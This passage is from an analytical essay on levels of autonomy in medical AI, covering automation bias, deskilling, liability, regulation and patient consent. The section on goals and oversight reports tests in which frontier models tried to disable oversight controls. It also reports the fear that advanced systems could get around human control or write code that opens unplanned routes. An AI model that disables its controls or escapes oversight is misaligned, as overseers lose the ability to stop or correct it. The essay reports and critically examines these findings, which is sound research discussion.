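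Showing physicians an AI's evidence may not stop them from accepting its wrong answers. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when physicians had the right answer and CORA had the wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's citations supported its answer. If they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The citations also helped physicians who had started with a wrong answer, who were more than twice as likely to accept a correct one if it seemed well supported. The numbers are small, and questions with convincing citations for the wrong answer may simply be harder. But in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

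Warnings about specific cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may be better at spotting planted errors than ones they would have made themselves.

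Most of this evidence comes from simulations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments. This result does not show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

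### Approving each action

Approval makes the clinician a reviewer of someone else's decision. To stop an error, the reviewer has to know better than the AI and then stick to that view. The counts that Chanda and colleagues published show how often both happened:

- CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions.
- The physicians had started with the right answer in 48 of the 92 (52%).
- They kept it in 31 of the 48 (65%).

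The physicians therefore ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions, or 34%. By the same counts, CORA's help raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, still below the 87.5% that CORA achieved alone.

Trials of other language models have had similar results. According to *AI Consilium*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning in a 2024 trial, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In two later trials, AI did improve physicians' performance, but physicians with AI still did not necessarily beat the AI alone. These results cast serious doubt on the assumption that a human reviewer always adds safety. But a clinician who can examine the patient may notice things that a written case leaves out.

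Review also does little when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, because a clinician who sees that the AI agrees has little reason to look again. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that this "false confirmation" affects 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the AI are.

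Reviewers seem to do better when they have first-hand knowledge of what they are checking. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who took part in the conversation can recognise a sentence that nobody said, but omissions are harder to spot because they leave no incorrect text to notice.

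Careful review takes time, so a hospital may not be able to make approval both quick and thorough. *For the record* describes a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent, and the AI did not consistently save time.

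Telling reviewers that they are responsible may not help either. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) divided 96 physicians in China into four groups of 24. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and could revise their own if the two differed.

| What the researchers told the group | Correct final diagnoses |
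|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depends on the situation, with a reminder whenever the physician and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. Equal responsibility may have made the physicians less accurate, though that result could be due to chance, and it made their confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. The reminders that appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed helped most, but they could not prevent false confirmation because they never appeared when the two agreed. Liu and Wu also caution that physicians might ignore the reminders over time.

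### Monitoring and taking over

If a system acts without waiting for approval, the person watching it has little to do until something goes wrong. They then have to notice the problem, work out the patient's condition and take control, perhaps within seconds.

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments on how automation affects the people who work with it. They ranked the systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over a later stage of a task or does more of the work within a stage. As the degree rose:

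- routine performance improved;
- workload fell, but the pattern was weaker;
- people performed worse when the automation failed;
- situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what was going on, got worse.

People were most likely to become worse at handling failures when a system went from analysing information to selecting an action. A ward monitor that calculates a risk score analyses information, while software that recommends a drug selects an action. This shift comes before AI goes from assistive to autonomous, so a clinician's ability to handle failures may decline while they are still approving every decision.

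Onnasch and colleagues summarised each experiment by whether its differences were statistically significant, which depends partly on the number of participants. Their analysis is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubted that the pattern held in realistic workplaces, also questioned whether ranking results this way could support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness. And all 18 experiments predate today's clinical AI. They give a hospital good reason to expect a trade-off but don't show how long an anaesthetist would need to take over from a particular machine.

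Bitterman and colleagues proposed two precautions for systems that reduce a clinician's involvement without ending it. Developers could build in alerts that keep the clinician engaged, and hospitals could rehearse system failures in simulations.

### Losing practice

A clinician can take over a task only if they can still do it. In colonoscopy, AI can mark possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the change and 22.4% in the three months after.

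The doctors may have come to depend on the AI, but other things also changed between the two periods the study compared. Critics pointed out that the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would last.

Training with AI might also improve doctors' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared the later, independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. With only six people, the difference could easily come from individual talent. The two findings are compatible in any case, since a trainee may learn from having polyps pointed out, while an experienced doctor may stop looking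 as hard. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence on both effects as scarce.

Autonomous systems raise a further problem for training because they take away the easy cases. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on four workshops about a system that analyses cells from the oesophagus. The 31 participants, who included pathologists, software developers and patients' representatives, expected pathologists to keep the hardest cases and oversee the rest. Some asked how junior pathologists would learn to deal with hard cases if AI handled all the straightforward ones.

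### When nobody checks

Once no clinician is involved, safety depends on the system's accuracy and on what happens to the patient next. Muyskens, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *When can we Kick (Some) Humans "Out of the Loop"?*, argue that removing the human can be permissible, and even desirable, under conditions such as these:

- the AI is at least as accurate as human experts;
- an error would carry little risk;
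- the gain in wellbeing is significant;
- the task is not an essentially human one.

Their example is Spine AI, which reads MRI scans for lumbar spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal in the lower back. A clinician sees the patient before and after the scan, so a false alarm is unlikely to lead to needless surgery. The condition is usually not life-threatening. Where radiologists are scarce, the alternative to an AI reading may be a long wait or a worse reading.

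The example supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Muyskens and colleagues would remove the radiologist but keep the surgeon, who decides whether to operate. They report that Spine AI cut reporting time from about ten minutes to three, but with a radiologist supervising, so removing the radiologist could save at most three more minutes. One of the paper's authors helped develop Spine AI.

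Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, consider four arguments against full automation in medicine. The first is that AI learns from data that fallible people have collected and labelled. Verdicchio and Perin concede that this isn't conclusive, since some systems already seem more accurate than trained professionals. The second is that attackers can reverse an AI's result by altering a few pixels in an image, a change humans can't see. The third is that a doctor who can't explain how the system reached a diagnosis can't properly inform the patient. The fourth is that medicine will always have unusual cases that call for human intuition.

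The second and fourth arguments support keeping someone available for unusual cases, but not necessarily to check every ordinary one. The third argument is weaker against Spine AI, which highlights the parts of the scan it used. The human alternative also matters. One participant in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops argued that an overloaded health service that refuses to use AI "also won't build trust".

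### Patients' trust

Patients may care whether a person is involved even if the machine is right. Nare and Jurewicz (2024), in *Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems*, asked 12 people in Oklahoma to act as emergency patients with heart symptoms. Each received one risk classification from a person, one from a tablet, and one from a tablet with a person confirming the result. They rated their trust in each result from 1 to 10.

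| Who gave the classification | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Tablet, confirmed by a person | 9.08 |
| Person alone | 8.78 |
| Tablet alone | 7.86 |

The tablet alone scored significantly lower than the other two, though a score of 7.86 hardly indicates distrust. The difference between the other two was too small to be meaningful. The classification was correct every time, so the participants were not reacting to mistakes. But the study was very small, a researcher played the clinician, and nobody was actually ill.

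Using AI can also affect how patients see their doctor. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (Iong, 2026) cites a study in which decision-support software left overall trust in physicians about the same but lowered some patients' opinion of the physicians' competence and integrity, most noticeably among women in high-risk situations. Iong suggests that some patients may wonder why their doctor needs a machine's help.

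### Who answers for an error

Bitterman and colleagues tied liability to their levels. With assistive AI (Levels 1 and 2), the clinician makes the final judgement and so should be liable. For autonomous AI, they cited the AMA's recommendation that developers should be liable for the system's errors. Level 3 falls between the two because a clinician is available as backup, so liability should depend on whether the AI caused the error directly or the clinician caused it after stepping in.

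Under this rule, a physician would be responsible for a wrong renewal in the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, and the company usually would be in the later phases. The rule works well when one party clearly hands over to the other. It is less clear when a physician reviews a renewal the next day, after the patient has taken the first tablet, and misses the problem. The AI made the original error, but the physician could have limited the harm.

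Abramoff and colleagues require developers of autonomous AI to accept liability. This gives a company a reason to test its product thoroughly and gives an injured patient someone to claim against. But a company can avoid the label "autonomous", and the liability, by requiring a clinician's signature even if the clinician does little checking.

The evidence on automation bias makes it harder to defend placing all liability for assistive AI on clinicians. A physician may be unable to verify an output, may have only minutes to review it and, as in Liu and Wu's experiment, may not become more accurate when told that they bear full responsibility. According to Iong, a physician can face a malpractice claim for following a flawed recommendation and, as AI becomes standard in a field, might also face one for ignoring a correct recommendation. Fear of the second kind of claim could push physicians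 to defer to the AI against their own judgement.

Iong's solution is to assign every use of AI in health care to an identifiable person or organisation. The treating physician would remain primarily liable for decisions made with assistive AI. As autonomy rises, more of the liability would pass to the organisations behind the system, with insurance and continued monitoring after the product goes on sale. There are two main candidates:

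- **The manufacturer**, under product liability. This is simple if the software had a coding error when it was sold. It is harder if the software has gone on learning, because the manufacturer may argue that the fault developed later.
- **The hospital**, which already answers for its staff's negligence. It can vet and monitor the system and can usually afford to pay compensation, but the risk may discourage it from using helpful AI.

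A third proposal would make the AI a legal person that patients could sue. Iong rejects this, partly because it could let the people who built or used the system escape responsibility. No jurisdiction has adopted the proposal in full.

Verdicchio and Perin reject, on philosophical grounds, the idea that an AI system can be morally responsible. In their view, a morally responsible agent must be able to deliberate and must be aware of its decisions as its own. An AI system might be able to deliberate to a large extent, but it lacks that awareness. Blaming it would communicate nothing, because neither the system nor society would regard the act as the system's own. People can still suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, but as a precaution rather than a punishment. Philosophers such as Floridi and Sanders disagree and accept that an agent without a mind can be a moral agent.

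If Verdicchio and Perin are right, humans remain responsible at every level of autonomy, but it is still unclear which humans. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want clinicians to keep authority over every AI output, because only a clinician can take responsibility for what is right for a particular patient. This is hard to reconcile with an AI screener whose negative results no clinician sees. Abramoff and colleagues would say that the screener's developer has taken on the responsibility. Both positions keep a human answerable, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues expect a clinician to respond to the patient as a person, which a company does not do by paying compensation.

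### Whom people blame

Public opinion follows these theories only loosely. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians are more likely to blame developers and institutions. In experiments, mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched the standard of care. Hospitals attracted more blame after an AI-related error unless the clinicians had visibly engaged with the AI's output. This gives hospitals an incentive to document human review, even if the review catches few errors.

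Few studies have measured how blame shifts as autonomy rises. In a September 2026 protocol, Dina and colleagues plan to show about 300 Romanian adults four scenarios about facial reconstruction, ranging from AI that analyses scans to AI that produces a plan the surgeon rarely changes. Participants will divide responsibility among the surgeon, the hospital, the developer and unavoidable medical uncertainty. The researchers predict that blame will move from the surgeon to the developer, but the protocol contains no results.

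### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats most medical AI as high-risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and the Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under the Act, oversight should also suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The Act classifies systems mainly by risk and does not number or define levels of autonomy.

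These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

New EU product liability rules apply sooner, to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Directive 2024/2853 expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise from later updates or learning under its control, which partly addresses Iong's concern about software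 that changes after sale. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault. The product liability rules don't use autonomy levels either.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

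1. It does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or other medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on these conditions cited automation bias as a reason to treat software differently if it gave a single specific answer or supported an urgent decision. Under the more lenient January 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions.

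The exemption has no numbered levels, and it isn't the same as the assistive category. A program that flags suspicious areas on a mammogram is assistive, but it remains a medical device because it analyses an image. The fourth condition assumes that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation will do so. Even then, Chanda and colleagues' results show that a physician can look at the sources and still be misled. The AMA's autonomous levels are numbered, but they describe services for billing and do not determine who is liable.

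### What patients must be told

Consent requires a patient to understand what they are agreeing to. Iong asks whether this is possible when even experts can't explain a system's recommendation in detail. The health professionals in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops wanted less than a full account of the software. They wanted to know why it had flagged a particular area so that they could discuss the result with the patient. An explanation may therefore be worth giving to support consent, even if it does little to reduce automation bias.

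The participants disagreed about whether patients needed to be told about the AI. Pathologists and developers pointed out that laboratories don't tell patients how they process slides, and asked why AI should be an exception. Legal and ethical experts added that Britain's National Health Service doesn't generally let patients choose the method of diagnosis. Others worried about patients who distrust AI but might have no alternative in future. One suggestion was to give everyone a basic overview of what the AI does, with more detail for those who want it. Several thought information mattered most after an error, when a patient may want a second opinion or compensation.

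European data-protection law adds a duty that depends on a system's autonomy. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them, with exceptions that include explicit consent. The article does not apply if a clinician has real involvement in the decision. Redrup Hill and colleagues found that experts were unsure whether an AI's report on a sample counts as a "decision", since someone else usually decides on the treatment. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrites the British version of the article but keeps tighter limits on decisions that use health data.

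American states differ on whether a clinician's review removes the duty to tell patients about AI. Since January 2025, California has required health facilities and practices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information, and to explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care even if a clinician reviews its output. In China, the debate is about how much more a physician should explain as AI takes a larger part in care, as Zhang's four levels reflect.

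## Whether the number of levels changes where ethical concerns appear

Authors who link ethical concerns to autonomy levels disagree about where on the scale those concerns arise. Some see the main danger at the top, others in the middle, and Zhang sees the physician's duties growing at every step. Their scales range from two to six levels, and this difference might explain the disagreement.

The number of levels might not affect where ethical concerns appear. If a concern arises whenever a person stops doing a particular job, adding levels only changes the number of the level where it appears. But a scale with more levels could distinguish concerns that a coarser one groups together. The thresholds between levels could also create new concerns, because legal duties attach to them and developers can design products to stay just below them.

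### Where authors place the concerns

| Scale | Levels | Where the main concern appears | What changes there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive and autonomous AI | 2 | At the only threshold | A clinician no longer reviews the output first |
| China's division of medical software | 2 | At the only threshold | The software begins to support decisions |
| Adewumi and colleagues | 3 | Level 3, without human oversight | The system can develop its own objectives |
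| Zhang | 4 | Grows at every level | The physician controls less and explains more |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 5 | Mostly at the top | The AI model writes and runs new code |
| Shujaat | 6 (L0–L5) | L3 | The system carries out clinical tasks |
| Yang and colleagues | 6 (0–5) | Levels 4 and 5 | The robot makes medical decisions |

Two-part schemes can differ in where they place their single threshold. Zhang describes how Chinese regulators separate software that supports clinical decisions from software that only provides reference information. If the algorithm is not yet well established, they put decision-support software in Class III, the highest-risk class of medical device, and other software in Class II. A program that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to accept or reject is therefore above the Chinese threshold but below the more common one between assistive and autonomous AI.

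The best comparison is between the two scales that both have six levels. Shujaat puts the turning point at L3, where a system first acts on the clinical environment instead of only informing the dentist. Yang and colleagues were more concerned about Levels 4 and 5, where a robot would in effect be practising medicine. The FDA regulates medical devices but not medical practice, so it was unclear who would oversee such a robot.

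The authors' concerns can explain this difference, but the number of levels can't. A robot that carries out a task after a clinician starts it is at L3 on Shujaat's scale and Level 2 on Yang's. Yang and colleagues would have put the turning point at Level 2 if they had worried most about machines acting, and Shujaat would have put it nearer L4 if the main worry had been machines making medical decisions.

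Problems also begin before Shujaat's turning point. At L2, dentists may accept recommendations too readily, and at L3 they may fail to step in even though they can. The clinician is mainly accountable up to L2. At L3, Shujaat's checklist divides responsibility between the clinician and the "system", which is odd because software can't pay compensation or answer to a court. Elsewhere, Shujaat more plausibly divides responsibility among clinicians, developers, institutions and regulators.

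The level of autonomy that raises concern can also depend on the patient. Shujaat suggests that a level that is safe for adults may be unsafe for children, because children move more during scans, their teeth and jaws are still developing, and a caregiver usually has to consent for them.

### Who bears responsibility on a four-level scale

Zhang's four levels determine who is responsible for harm as well as what a physician must disclose.

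| Zhang level | Who bears responsibility |
|---|---|
| Tool-type | The physician, even for a transcription error by the software |
| Advisor-type | The physician for the clinical decision; the developer for defects in the algorithm |
| Collaborative | The patient for the final choice, after a full explanation |
| Autonomous | Mainly the developer if the AI goes beyond what the patient authorised; otherwise mainly the patient |

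Under the rule for autonomous AI, a patient injured by a surgical robot doing exactly what they authorised would bear most of the responsibility if the physician had explained the risks beforehand. The developer would be liable only in proportion to its fault. But a patient under anaesthetic can't watch the robot, and few patients could judge its software in advance.

Zhang also describes lawsuits and a death that involved systems with much less autonomy. Sharp HealthCare, in California, faces a lawsuit over a tool that drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The plaintiffs, suing on behalf of a group that could exceed 100,000 patients, allege that the tool recorded the conversations and sent them to an outside company without adequate consent.

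The note-taking tool belongs at Zhang's lowest level, where physicians have the lightest duty to inform. Discussing this case, Zhang argues that providers must obtain separate consent to record and share such conversations. Yet Zhang later writes that a physician need not tell a patient about a voice transcription system. The scale grades the tool by its part in clinical decisions, so it does not cover the main concern, what happens to the recording.

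In another of Zhang's cases, a patient in the United Kingdom died within a week of a robot-assisted heart-valve repair in 2015. The surgeon admitted to having insufficient training and not fully disclosing the risks. The robot was a da Vinci, which is Level 0 on Yang's scale.

### Goals and oversight

Adewumi and colleagues are most worried about systems that develop their own objectives. They argue that a system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity. As evidence, they cite tests in which frontier models tried to disable oversight controls after researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal.

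Some philosophers reply that an AI would have no rational reason to change its final goal, because doing so would defeat the goal it already has. Adewumi and colleagues answer that intelligent beings can reconsider their goals. But disabling a control is different from adopting a new goal, and a model might disable its controls because it is still pursuing its original goal. The tests therefore support concern about models escaping oversight more directly than concern about level 3.

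Several of the paper's 12 arguments do not require level 3. A face-recognition program can be less accurate for some races while pursuing only the objective its developers set. Attackers can make a neural network misbehave by adding a few altered examples, sometimes fewer than 50, to its training data. Students may accept a chatbot's answers without thinking, even though the chatbot has no goals of its own.

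Adewumi and colleagues also cite an OECD count of AI incidents reported in the media. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose sharply from February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, to over 600. Part of the rise may reflect greater media interest in AI, and the count does not sort incidents by level of autonomy, so it offers little support for banning only the highest level.

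In their view, even a level 2 weapon, which does not set its own objectives, could threaten humanity's existence without responsible human oversight. If so, the lack of oversight seems to matter more than the level of autonomy. One proposal they cite would require people to keep the power to suspend an attack.

The level of autonomy still matters under human oversight, because a person cannot stop a system that can disable the stop button. Adewumi and colleagues fear that advanced systems will get around human control. They also leave developers and other stakeholders to decide what responsible oversight means in each field, so the line between the autonomous AI they accept and the fully autonomous AI they reject is unclear.

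### Fourteen values on a five-level scale

Mitchell and colleagues provide the most detailed account of how concerns change with autonomy. They collected descriptions of AI agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and identified 14 values that agents might support or harm. They then judged how giving an AI model more control of its program would affect each value.

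| Pattern | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk grows with autonomy | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security | An agent with access to a bank account could empty it |
| Risk exists at every level and grows | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness | A model's factual error becomes the basis for an agent's next action |
| Autonomy brings both risks and benefits | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance | An agent saves time but makes errors that take longer to untangle |
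| Risk exists at every level, and autonomy may help or harm | Equity, sustainability | An agent uses more energy but finds a way to reduce traffic |

Some of these risks grow gradually. If a simple processor summarises a patient's message incorrectly, a receptionist can compare the summary with the message. If a multi-step agent makes the same mistake, it may search for the wrong kind of appointment, book it and send the patient instructions. Someone then has to trace the error through several actions.

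Security risk rises more abruptly, at the fifth level, which is full autonomy. Up to the fourth level, the developer can block an agent's communication with outside parties, for example, but a fully autonomous agent can write code that opens a route the developer never considered. This is Mitchell and colleagues' clearest reason for treating full autonomy as a separate level.

Their appendix conflicts with the main text on two points. In the main text, humanlikeness becomes riskier with autonomy while equity has both risks and benefits, but the appendix swaps these descriptions. The main text also treats inconsistency as a risk at every level because language models can answer similar questions differently, but the appendix says the lowest-level systems have "completely predictable outputs for given inputs".

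The appendix also weakens the case for drawing the line at the fifth level. Mitchell and colleagues write there that some safety risks become impossible to predict or prevent at the fourth level, the multi-step agent. If so, their objection to full autonomy should also apply to many agents they would allow. They conclude that fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit, but the appendix lists possible benefits of full autonomy for six of the 14 values, including breakthrough solutions to environmental problems.

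These are Mitchell and colleagues' judgements about what could happen, and they did not measure how often harm occurs at each level. Seven of the 14 values carry risks at every level because the problem comes from the underlying model, so those risks would appear at the lowest level however many levels were defined.

### One sequence cut into two, three and six levels

A hypothetical example shows what happens to other concerns when the number of levels changes. A hospital uses software to control a patient's dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the software takes over more of the work at each of six steps.

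| Step | What the software does | What the clinician does | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Chooses and sets the dose | None of the three |
| 2 | Suggests a dose | Chooses and sets the dose | Automation bias |
| 3 | Sets the dose after approval | Approves each dose | Automation bias |
| 4 | Changes the dose by itself | Watches throughout and can take over | Automation bias, failed takeover, unclear responsibility |
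| 5 | Changes the dose and asks for help if uncertain | Answers requests for help | Failed takeover, unclear responsibility |
| 6 | Changes the dose without backup | Nothing | Unclear responsibility |

Automation bias can occur only if a clinician checks the software's output, and failed takeover only if a clinician is supposed to step in. Responsibility counts as unclear here if no clinician chose or approved the dose, because the hospital, the developer and any supervising clinician might then blame one another.

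The next table shows the level at which each concern first appears when the same six steps form a scale with six, three or two levels.

| Concern | Six levels | Three levels (steps 1–2, 3–4, 5–6) | Two levels (steps 1–3, 4–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Failed takeover | Level 4 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Unclear responsibility | Level 4 | Level 2 | Level 2 |

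Using fewer levels does not change where the concerns appear, because the clinician still does the same work at each step. But the coarser scales hide some differences. Level 1 now includes both a clinician who works without software and one who may follow its bad advice. In the two-level version, Level 2 includes both a clinician who may be slow to take over and a system with nobody available to take over. The hospital could improve training for the slow clinician, but training would be useless where nobody can take over.

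The position of the thresholds matters at least as much as their number. The six steps can be grouped, in order, into three levels in ten ways, but only one (steps 1, 2–3 and 4–6) starts a new level wherever one of these concerns first appears. Marking where concerns disappear as well would take five levels. A sixth level would add nothing for this purpose, because steps 2 and 3 raise the same concerns.

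The result also depends on how one defines a concern. Under Zhang's rule for advisor-type AI, a developer can be liable for a defect even when a physician makes the final decision. If that possibility is enough to make responsibility unclear, the concern first appears at step 2. It would then be at Level 1 on both coarser scales, even though the levels themselves would not have changed.

### When a person gives up a job

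The drug example supports the idea that oversight concerns arise when a person loses a role. Automation bias starts when the clinician no longer works out the dose alone, and failed takeover becomes possible when the clinician no longer approves each dose. Adding a level between these steps would change the level numbers attached to the concerns, but the clinician would face the same difficulties.

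A false alarm described by Mitchell and colleagues illustrates the same point. In 1980, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The computers had little autonomy, since they only raised an alarm. The main danger was that people might act on the alarm without checking it, as with the level 2 weapon that has no human overseer.

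This explanation fails for concerns that do not depend on a person's role. The privacy complaint against Sharp HealthCare would remain even if a doctor corrected every note. A biased model may also give worse advice to some patients even when a physician makes every decision. The physician might catch some of the errors, but the bias was not caused by handing a task to the model.

### What intermediate levels can reveal

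Existing studies of public attitudes have mostly compared care that uses AI with care that does not. Dina and colleagues argue that such studies cannot show where acceptance starts to fall as autonomy increases. Their planned experiment therefore uses four scenarios about facial reconstruction after an injury:

- **Imaging assistance:** the AI analyses the scans and the surgeon makes all the decisions.
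- **Decision support:** the AI proposes options and the surgeon chooses among them.
- **Outcome simulation:** the AI shows how the face might look, and the surgeon reviews the simulations before deciding.
- **Autonomous planning:** the AI produces a plan that the surgeon reviews but rarely changes.

Participants will rate how acceptable each scenario is on a scale from 1 to 7. Average ratings of 6, 5, 4 and 3, in order, would mean that acceptance falls steadily, while 6, 6, 6 and 3 would mean that people accept AI until it takes over the planning. A study with only the first and last scenarios would show a three-point drop in both cases and could not distinguish them.

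Each participant will read all four scenarios, so the researchers can compare each person's answers across scenarios. But if everyone read about autonomous planning last, they might rate it lower out of fatigue. The researchers will therefore use four different orders, in which each scenario appears once in every position and immediately follows each of the others once.

The experiment could also help test whether people become more concerned when a human loses their role. The surgeon decides in the first three scenarios, so acceptance should fall mainly at the fourth if people care most about who decides. A steady decline would suggest that they also react to how much the AI does or how advanced it seems. To help separate these possibilities, Dina and colleagues will ask separate questions about how much control the AI seems to have and how technically sophisticated it seems.

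The researchers plan a pilot with 50 people. Because everyone will see the same four scenarios, the results cannot show whether people would have different concerns if the scale had more or fewer levels. In a direct test, everyone would see the same systems but be randomly assigned to a scale with two, three or six levels. The researchers could compare where each group placed its concerns.

### Concerns that thresholds create

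A threshold can affect behaviour if a law or hospital policy attaches duties to it. Shujaat recommends testing software against existing records and expert judgement at L1 and L2, and in prospective clinical studies at L3. Prospective studies follow new patients, so they usually take longer and cost more, which gives a developer a reason to keep a product at L2.

A small design change could be enough to keep software at a lower level. Shujaat assigns L2 to software that designs a surgical guide for a dentist to approve, and L3 to software that also sends the approved design for manufacture automatically. A developer could keep the software at L2 by adding a "send" button for the dentist to press. The button would do little to protect the patient, because the dentist would have approved the same design either way.

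China's two-part division creates a similar incentive. A developer with a new algorithm could try to have the software placed in Class II by describing its output as reference information instead of decision support, even though a doctor might rely on it just as heavily.

Under Zhang's rules, reclassifying a system could shift responsibility without any change to the software. Zhang calls the intensive-care system at Tianjin Haihe Hospital collaborative, so a patient who has received a full explanation is responsible for the final choice. If a court called it advisor-type instead, the physician would be responsible. The hospital would therefore have an interest in having the system classified as collaborative, the higher level.

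The rule for autonomous AI gives developers a reason to seek broad authorisation. If a consent form allowed a surgical robot to do "whatever is necessary", its developer could argue that the patient had authorised almost anything the robot did. The patient would then bear most of the responsibility. This problem comes from the rule Zhang attaches to the level, and would not arise if the level were only a description.

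More levels could weaken a developer's incentive to stay just below a threshold. Suppose a regulator introduces five safety checks. On a two-level scale, all five would begin at the only threshold, so a developer just below it could avoid them all. On a six-level scale, the regulator could add one check at each of the five thresholds, and a developer who stayed just below the next level would avoid only the check added there. But there would also be more thresholds to argue about, and the benefit would disappear if the regulator put all five checks at one of them.

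None of these papers documents a medical developer changing a product to avoid a higher level. The incentives are clear from the rules, but their practical effect is unknown.

### How survey options shape the answers

The choice of levels can also affect what researchers learn about people's concerns. In *Stakeholder-Reported Requirements for Future Artificial Intelligence Decision Support in Periodontal Care*, Ayash, Ismailova and colleagues (2026) surveyed 33 dentists in Kazakhstan about AI for gum disease. They asked the dentists how much autonomy the country's laws allowed AI to have in diagnosing periodontitis, a serious form of the disease.

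| Option | Dentists who chose it |
|---|---|
| Low autonomy: AI processes data and the clinician decides | 10 (30.3%) |
| Medium autonomy: AI proposes options | 6 (18.2%) |
| Decision support that a clinician must verify | 6 (18.2%) |
| AI as a second opinion | 6 (18.2%) |
| Full autonomy is prohibited and the doctor always chooses | 5 (15.2%) |

All five options keep the clinician in control. If the researchers had combined them, every dentist would have appeared to support human control, because the survey offered no alternative. Ayash and colleagues therefore warn that the answers cannot show whether dentists would accept or reject autonomous AI.

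The survey's answers also do not form a proper sequence of levels. A dentist could consistently want AI to propose options, want a clinician to verify them and believe that full autonomy should be illegal, but the survey allowed only one answer. The question also mixed dentists' understanding of the law with their own preferences, and a dentist might favour more autonomy than they thought the law allowed.

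An autonomous option would have made the Kazakh dentists' answers more informative. Ayash and colleagues cite a survey of 53 dentists in Bulgaria in which 54.7% preferred clinician-guided AI diagnosis and only 3.8% trusted fully automated diagnosis. The low figure is informative because respondents could express trust in full automation. The Kazakh dentists might have answered differently, since the surveys asked different questions in different countries.

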